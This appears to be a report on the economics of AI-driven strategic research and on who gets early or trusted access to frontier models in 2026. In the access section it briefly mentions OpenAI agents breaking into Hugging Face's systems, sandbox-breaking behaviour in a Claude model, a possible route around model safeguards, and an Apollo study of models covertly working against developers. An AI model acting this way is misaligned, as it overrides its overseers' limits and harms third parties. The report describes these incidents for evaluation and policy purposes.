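The cost formula treats each result as either usable or not. Some research instead improves something by degrees, and the buyer wants to know whether an AI or a person delivers more improvement for the same money. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the two deliver the same improvement. The AI is the better buy below that budget and the person above it.

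METR sees current agents make quick gains at first and then stall, while people improve more slowly but keep going. The expenditure horizon depends on this pattern, so an AI that beat people at every budget would not have one.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

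To price the human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six changes that together made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised the model's estimates because they were lower than what the contributors reported. METR arrived at about 16 hours for each 1 per cent of speedup, which it priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed, so the $2,500 already includes the cost of failures. It excludes computing, which cost $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

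Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for model use and experiments. They included GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.8 from Anthropic. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the tests, so their horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, with a speed-up of about 1 per cent.

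Some of this improvement was unusable, though the headline horizons include all of it. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas from these two models, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

These figures also depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1 per cent speed-up by a person cost $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR calls its estimate highly uncertain, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the dollar amounts.

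A buyer should usually stop paying for the AI well before it reaches its expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 1 per cent speed-up with its first $500 and nothing afterwards. A person would have charged $2,500 for the same gain, so stopping at $500 saves the buyer $2,000. If the agent keeps running until it has spent $2,500, it reaches the horizon and the saving is gone. METR therefore suggests the largest such saving as an alternative measure, and says it reflects the agent's economic value somewhat better.

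Like METR's time-horizon tasks, the speedrun produces results that a computer can score, but most strategic research does not. METR also tested agents working alone, while most organisations would have staff and AI work together. The tested models are no longer the newest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are missing, and that Anthropic claims Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends.

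### Whether AI labour is getting dearer

The cost ratio is the inference cost of a task an AI completes, divided by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. At a ratio of 5 per cent, an AI does $100 of human work for $5. If the ratio rises as models take on longer tasks, the most impressive results could become too expensive to use.

Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this may be happening. He took a METR chart of what several models could do at different levels of spending, and divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it to get an hourly rate he could compare with $120 for a human software engineer. The ratios in the table follow from his figures.

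| Model and task | Cost per hour of human work | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, where its performance levels off | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, tasks of about 2 hours | $120 | 100% |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | 33% |
| o3, tasks of about 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

A model fails half of the tasks at the limit of its time horizon. Dividing by the success rate, as in the cost formula, doubles the price of GPT-5's two-hour tasks to $240 per hour of completed work, excluding the cost of checking it.

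Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and concluded that practical uses of agents would lag further and further behind the METR trend. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, he did not plot hourly cost against release date, and he suspected that METR's estimated prices for the OpenAI models were several times too high.

An AI agent may cost more because its task is larger, in which case a person would cost more too, or because it uses more computing for each hour of human work it replaces. Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and one model does a one-hour task for $6, or 5 per cent of the human cost. If its successor does a ten-hour task for $60, it still costs 5 per cent as much as a person. If the successor needs $600, it costs 50 per cent as much. Developers can keep making progress at a constant percentage for as long as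 tasks keep growing, but progress that raises the percentage stops being worthwhile as the agent's cost approaches a person's.

Ord's hourly rates already account for task length, so this distinction does not refute him, but it does show why the choice of task matters. GPT-5 was cheap on 45-minute tasks and expensive on two-hour ones. If its successors do two-hour tasks for $13 an hour, the high price was temporary and arose because the work was at the edge of the model's ability. Ord accepts that such costs eventually fall, but he expects the fall to take longer over time. Settling the question would require measuring each new model's cost ratio on tasks of the same length.

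METR quotes two later studies on how newer models improve. McFadyen and colleagues (2026) found that gains between generations came mostly from completing more tasks, more reliably, and less from efficiency. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) saw both kinds of improvement in tests of simulated cyber attacks.

Gundlach and colleagues (2026), of the research group MIT FutureTech, concluded that a fixed level of AI capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. A foundation can therefore expect its computing bill for summaries of public reports to fall, but its bill may rise if it always wants the strongest model's view of a hard question.

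The wages of the people who supervise the AI follow neither trend. Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That figure excludes any help staff gave on tasks that failed. If half of the runs in the earlier example each needed two hours of help, the average run would cost $100 more, and the cost of a usable result would rise from $1,550 to $1,800. Cutting the price of the run from $20 to $2 would then save only $45 per usable result.

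## What many fast copies of an AI researcher would add

If the cost of a study falls tenfold, an organisation with a fixed budget can buy ten times as many studies. Total world output of AI research can grow faster than that, because companies also keep adding processors to run the models on. Once a model can do a piece of research, its developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. The copies work through the night, and they can share what one learns, either through notes that the others read or through further training that changes the model.

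80,000 Hours guesses that dozens of people work full time on AI macrostrategy, so even a few hundred copies would outnumber them. Tom Davidson of Forethought says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that there may be only "double digits" of top human researchers behind the biggest AI innovations, while a company with AI systems at that level could run thousands or millions of copies. He thinks a shortage of computing power is the strongest reason to doubt that this would lead to runaway progress.

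### How fast AI research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. They ask how fast it would grow after parity, the point at which AI contributes as much as all human researchers together. If the trends of early 2025 continued, their answer is at least 25-fold a year, from two inputs:

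- The cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Less than three years later, a model that did better on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04.
- The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, an estimate based largely on sales of Nvidia chips.

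Better prompting, tools and other improvements after the initial training might triple the growth, bringing it to 75-fold. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year.

The tenfold figure is less certain than it looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with a rule that running costs halve whenever effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. But in a footnote they derive a different rule for language models, in which running costs halve only when effective training compute quadruples. Under that rule, costs would fall only about 3.2-fold a year, and research effort would grow about 8-fold. The factor of three is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

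Growth would also depend on when parity arrives. In the conservative scenario, training runs have reached their maximum size by then and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Effort then grows 5-fold a year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year throughout the decade.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, partly because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising effort to the power of 0.75, so 100 times the effort counts as about 30 times, and 25 times the effort counts as about 11 times. The exponent comes from economic research on technology and may not suit strategic research. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite evidence that about half of the diminishing returns among human researchers come from a fall in average ability as a field expands,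 which wouldn't happen with identical copies. But identical copies are more likely than people to have the same idea.

### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred analysts

Averaging several people's estimates helps because some guess too high and others too low. If everyone makes the same mistake, the average contains it too. The correlation of their errors, ρ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The effective number of independent opinions among n people or models is:

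n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. A positive correlation of ρ between each pair of errors raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an equally precise average.

If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 100 copies count as about 3.3 independent ones (100 ÷ 30.7). Ten copies already count as 2.7, and adding more can never raise the count above 1 ÷ 0.3, which is also about 3.3. Suppose the mid-sized country in the earlier example asks 100 copies to estimate its chance of losing its foreign model, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The average of their estimates would typically be wrong by about 5.5 points, compared with 1 point if their errors were independent.

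The formula applies to repeated opinions on the same question. If a hundred copies instead each read a different supplier contract, they do the work of a hundred readers, although they may all misread the same kind of clause.

### How far models share errors

Several recent studies measured these correlations. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested teams of identical copies of small open-weight models. Three others tested panels of different models: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops.

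| Panel | Task | Correlation of errors | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Mathematics, science and general knowledge | 0.64 to 0.93, depending on the model | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | Checking product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
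| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three, three Gemini models and five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A correlation of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable guess for a mixed panel but too low for copies of one model. Stronger models also tend to share more errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

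People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on the same kind of sentence task count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions. At that level of correlation, a hundred annotators would count as about 6 to 11. Analysts who trained at the same universities and work in the same ministry might share even more of their errors.

Mixing models makes their errors more independent but doesn't always make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of opinions from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weak models to six frontier models. On one dataset, the majority vote of these 11 models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while a three-model panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 per cent. On the other dataset, the larger panel was more accurate, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15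 models scored 84.3 per cent and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

Mixing different models helps more with numerical estimates than with right-or-wrong questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked five small models from different developers for rough estimates and averaged the answers. The average's error was 26 per cent smaller than a typical model's, and also smaller than the best model's. When the same five models voted on right-or-wrong questions, the vote was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the strongest model.

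A government that wants a probability should therefore probably average several different models. Choosing among policy options is more like a vote, and the best model might do better alone. But Kohli points out that identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers, which buyers of strategic advice seldom do. A mixed panel is a sensible precaution when the best model is unknown. All these measurements come from questions with known answers, so the correlation between models' errors could be quite different on strategic questions. It would be high if every model relied on the same false premise, as the designers of the war games that RAND criticised did.

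Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. A minister who hears that a hundred copies recommend the same plan should give their agreement no more weight than that of about three advisers.

Many copies are more useful for finding options than for choosing between them. In the test of rough estimates, a single answer was within a factor of ten of the truth 31.6 per cent of the time. With 30 copies, at least one answer was that close 57.3 per cent of the time, but the average of the answers was that close only 33.4 per cent of the time. A project can run many copies to collect ideas but still needs someone who can recognise the good ones.

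Letting copies read each other's answers also has limited value. On school mathematics problems, revising after reading one other copy's answer raised accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, and revising after reading 29 answers raised it by 26.6. Much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason, since the models had to give their first answer before explaining it. Two models that reasoned before answering gained more from voting than the others, so these results may understate what larger reasoning models can gain.

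### The people who read and decide

Research is useful only once somebody reads it, believes it and acts on it. Suppose a ministry needs 12 weeks to decide how to prepare for losing access to the foreign AI model it uses, with 8 weeks for the study and 4 for reading, consultation and approval. If AI cuts the study to one day, the decision still takes just over 4 weeks. That is about three times as fast, and running more copies would barely speed it up further.

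MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thinking and institutional schedules to slow decisions in this way, even with very good AI advisers. One of their examples is the American drug regulator, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They compare rapid AI progress to a century in which technology advanced as usual but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

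Software development shows a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A team has to review new code and decide to release it, and then users have to want it. Likewise, people have to review a strategic study, decide what to do about it and carry out the decision.

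The comparison with software could overstate or understate the benefit of extra strategic research. Strategic recommendations lack the automatic tests that code has, so review could hold back strategic research even more than software. But the number of releases is a poor guide to the value of strategic research. The ministry needs one good decision about its foreign model, and twenty extra studies could improve that decision without leading to any others. Organisations that now have no analysts could also benefit from their first few studies. The gap in software may also narrow if companies change how they review code.

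### An industry in which every company delegates

An organisation could avoid waiting for people to read the AI's research by letting AI make the decisions. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, by Neshenko and Ryall, uses a formal model to examine what would happen if every company in an industry did this. This is the model whose self-confirming equilibrium came up earlier.

In Neshenko and Ryall's model, each company has an AI agent with a catalogue of perhaps trillions of business models. The agent forecasts the profits from each over a fixed number of periods, and the company adopts the one with the highest forecast. The agent then updates its forecasts by Bayes' rule, but it never sees what the other options would have earned, so one that looks poor at the start may never be tried. As the forecasts for the options in use improve, the agent has less and less reason to try anything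 else. Neshenko and Ryall prove that the whole market eventually settles into this state, possibly long before the agents have tried everything in their catalogues.

In the paper's example, two companies sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each company's agent can choose to produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Each agent initially estimates a profit of 837 from the lowest output and 778 from the middle one, so both companies produce 22.5. The price is usually 55, which gives each a profit of about 1,013. If one company raised its output to 30 while the other stayed at 22.5, it would earn 1,125, at least until its rival responded. Neither agent discovers this because neither ever tries the higher output. The companies share a monopoly's profit without ever agreeing to, and their customers pay more.

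A manager could break the lock-in by adding a business model that the agent's catalogue lacks. Suppose a search for one succeeds with probability η and would save the company s per period, and the market then takes d periods to settle. With probability ω, the company keeps the saving. Otherwise, a price war costs it as much as it would have saved. One unit of profit next period is worth δ today, V is the value of carrying on as before, K is the cost of the search and φ is the expected loss from disruption. The search is worthwhile only if:

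ηδ<sup>d</sup>(2ω − 1)s ÷ (1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δ<sup>d</sup>)V

Suppose η is 0.5, δ is 0.9, d is 3, ω is 0.8 and s is 100. The left side is then about 219. If carrying on is worth 5,000, the last term alone is 678, so the manager should refuse even a free search. If carrying on is worth only 1,000, the last term is 136, and the search is worthwhile as long as K and φ together are below about 83. There is therefore less reason to disturb the current arrangement when it is more profitable. This result depends partly on the harsh assumption that the company loses its usual profits while the market settles.

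The prediction covers only a company's business model, so a company locked into one model can still launch new products every year if that model calls for them. People get stuck in the same way. Neshenko and Ryall cite earlier research on managers who underinvested in better processes because they learned only from what they had tried.

The special role for managers rests on the assumption that current AI systems can't notice that their own catalogue is incomplete. Some of the evidence for this is out of date. Neshenko and Ryall cite a 2023 finding that AI systems did much worse than people on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original version. The gap in reasoning is clearly smaller than it was, although solving puzzles is not the same as noticing a missing business model.

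Even an agent without that ability might avoid some of the lock-in. The model's agents try an untested option only when their forecasts favour it. A developer could instead program them to test a few unpromising options, which would cost some profit but correct some of their mistaken forecasts. Running more copies would not correct these forecasts, because the copies would all learn from the same decisions.

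## Who gets early access to frontier models, and on what terms

In 2026 the public often had to wait weeks or months for the strongest AI models. Developers used them first, followed by government testers and selected companies. In June the US government intervened twice in who could have access.

Early access means using a model before it is released to the public. Trusted access means using a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that the developer gives only to vetted users. A security firm may have both while a model is new, and keep its trusted access after the public gets a version with more safeguards.

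### Six dimensions of access

Two organisations with access to the same model may be able to do very different things with it, depending on six dimensions:

- **Timing.** A user may get the model months before the public, on the same day or later.
- **Version.** Developers add safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking. Some users get a version with these reduced or switched off.
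- **Depth.** Most users can only send queries and read the answers. A few can fine-tune the model or inspect its weights, the numbers that it learned in training.
- **Computing power.** A budget for ten agents buys much less work than a budget for ten thousand.
- **Purpose.** The terms may allow any lawful use or only one kind, such as finding flaws in the user's own software.
- **Withdrawal and publication.** The developer may be able to end the access without notice, and users may need permission to publish what they find.

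Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to use forthcoming models, including o3-mini, through an API. They could use the models only for safety research, so using o3-mini to compare a government's trade options would have broken the terms. They also could not share their access or train another model on the outputs. OpenAI could read their queries to enforce the terms and could end their access without notice. The terms set no computing budget and no rule on publication.

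Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three depths of access for outside evaluators in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

- With black-box access, evaluators send queries, see the outputs and get basic documentation.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and may be able to fine-tune it.
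- With white-box access, they get the weights, the architecture, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

Hurel and colleagues then use a matrix to give an indicative severity for each combination of six types of access and seven security risks. The types range from simple queries to access to the hardware that runs the model. The risks include theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. In general, deeper access allows a more rigorous evaluation but creates a greater security risk.

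The ratings are informed opinion from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers, rather than counts of incidents. Google supported the project. The matrix covers only outside evaluators of closed models, so it is of little use for judging the risks of ordinary customers' access.

### Testing a model and using it

Evaluators get access to a model to find out what it can do or whether its safeguards hold, while users get access for the work it produces. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add to the evidence for them.

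Testers often get a less restricted version of a model than any customer does. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the company's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). But if an institute is only allowed to test whether a model can attack a network, it can't use the model for strategic advice.

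Testing has some strategic value. Officials who see a model a month early learn what companies and hostile states will soon be able to do, and can plan for it even if they never ask the model for advice.

### Internal use

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model before release, or without releasing it at all. It offers the earliest access and the best terms. Staff can work with the model while it is still in training, remove its safeguards, change its weights and run as many copies as the company's processors allow. They can use it for any purpose the company likes, and normally only the company can stop them.

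Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what two of the company's models did before their release on 9 November. They helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In 30 hours, they also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. These are the company's own claims, but they show internal use can go well beyond testing.

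OpenAI gave a larger demonstration in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI claimed the month before. Anyone can read the manuscripts, and many include proofs that a computer can verify, but outsiders cannot give the model a new problem.

A developer could handle strategic research the same way, publishing some studies and keeping others private. Outsiders would not know what the company had asked about its rivals or regulators. The published studies would also be much harder to check than mathematical proofs.

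A company can have a great deal of computing power for internal use. Before the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI said it had used 700,000 processor-hours, equivalent to about 80 processors running for a year, to attack its own systems and find weaknesses (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Testing that late could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for a living and wants to work inside AI developers, so it stands to gain from this argument,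 but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Delaying a release for safety reasons can extend a developer's lead if its staff keep using the model. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed in November to their recent pauses in testing and releasing models. But OpenAI's September pause also restricted internal use. The Press Trust of India reports that the company said it would stop most training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models.

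### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access to members of a new programme for securing important software rather than releasing the model to the public. The programme, which Anthropic describes in *Project Glasswing*, included 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

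Members used the model for defensive security work. They accessed it through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits. Divided evenly among about 50 members, the full amount would be about $2 million each, enough for about 16 billion output tokens.

Anthropic made these decisions itself, without any legal order. The cloud companies own the processors, so they could in principle also have refused to run the model, but the owner of the computing power did not decide who got access in any of the 2026 cases described here.

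On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements, and a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company had a lot of discretion in applying this standard. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

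Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its skill in security to its broader ability with software. It could presumably have written strategic studies too, but that was not the programme's purpose.

On 9 June, Anthropic changed how it divided access by releasing two models of the same class. The public got Fable 5, which passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Members of the restricted programme could upgrade to Mythos 5. This let ordinary customers use a model of this class for most strategic work, though at first for only three days.

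### Government previews

The US government already had some access to unreleased models. Hurel and colleagues note that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and made voluntary testing agreements with developers. The government's access under these agreements depends on the developers' consent. In 2025 the government refocused the centre on national security. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

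On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a framework in which developers could voluntarily give the government a new model up to 30 days before its wider release. The purpose is to vet the model for national security risks, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The framework was still unfinished when O'Brien's Associated Press story appeared more than three weeks later.

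RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls this a "preview before the preview", because the government gets the model ahead of the developer's other trusted partners. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI complains that there is no public account of what the access involves. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how deeply officials may inspect a model, or whether officials may use it for their own work beyond testing it.

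European law takes almost the opposite approach. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The office can compel developers to cooperate, and the rules are public. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator.

An American developer might find it hard to refuse the government a voluntary preview. RUSI argues that giving the government early access can help a company win public contracts, and that a company already in conflict with the government has little leverage. Ten days after the executive order, the government showed that it could also compel companies.

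### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI, the government cited technologies essential to national security and disagreed with Anthropic about a possible way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disputed the order.

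The directive applied to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, so it restricted internal use as well. Anthropic shut off access for all customers, including Americans, whom the directive did not bar from using the models. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably exclude foreign nationals alone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for the US Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

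The invented country in the earlier example worried about losing its foreign model for 90 days or more, much longer than the 18 days in the real case. But the real case supports two assumptions in that example. The supplier obeyed an order it disagreed with, and a second American supplier would have been poor protection, because on the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched its own new model only for selected customers in the United States.

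Earlier, on 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Defense Department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho note that defence and security agencies had reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, which are close to strategic research. One court has since blocked a key designation, but an appeals court upheld another, which lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

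### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On 26 June, OpenAI announced three new models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and officials asked it to start the release with a small group. According to Roytburg and Nolan, OpenAI sent the government customers' names, and the government gave feedback.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. No order required it to cooperate, but the government had taken a rival's models offline two weeks earlier, which must have made the request harder to refuse. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan object that there were no published criteria and that rejected customers could not appeal.

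The first users got Sol with its safeguards on, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The government approved customers rather than individual tasks, so an approved company could presumably have used Sol for market strategy as well as security work. In this respect the preview suited strategic research better than Project Glasswing did, although a think tank would still have needed OpenAI to propose it for approval.

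GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

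Early access to Astra gave users a head start of only a few days for most kinds of work. The advantage was much greater for advanced cyber work, because the public version does not offer the same service. OpenAI applied its own policy here, whereas in June it had acted at the government's request.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits.

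A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

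Even this is not full white-box access as Hurel and colleagues define it, because it excludes the architecture. But METR can see how the company works, which it could not learn from the weights alone.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
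| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The right to redact soon proved important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which governments and rival developers want to know. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers know that they cannot check much of the reasoning behind its conclusions.

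Evaluators can also lack independence from developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

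OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, each gets the resources its project needs, which can include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training, and Goodfire will examine the models during training.

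In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The terms support his reading, because they tie access to the needs of one project, which makes it narrower than an employee's.

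The accord may bring more evaluators into more companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. All of this access is for testing, so an embedded evaluator who asked an unreleased model for advice on the evaluator's own strategy would be outside the terms.

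### Gemini 4 Argon and Mythos 5.2

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. With that announcement, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all limited the first release of a leading model within about six months.

By November, Anthropic had turned its restrictions into a standing system. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

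Large companies that subscribe to Claude can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Because the product limits what they can do with the model, Anthropic does not need to vet each company for wider use.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. A defence ministry might not want its plans on a foreign company's servers for that long. Some customers of the cybersecurity programme can keep an existing exemption, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would store the data on the customer's side.

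### Whether strategy researchers qualify

None of the programmes described here admits policy or strategy researchers as such. OpenAI's 2024 programme was for safety research, Project Glasswing for defenders of critical software, and the Mythos 5.2 programmes are for cyber defenders and life scientists. The evaluators work on safety and security. RUSI's account of who seeks special access also covers only governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders.

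A strategy researcher could still get early access through an employer. An analyst in a government that previews models might learn what is coming, and one at a company on the approved list for GPT-5.6 might have been able to use it early. But an independent institute with a good strategic question had no programme to apply to.

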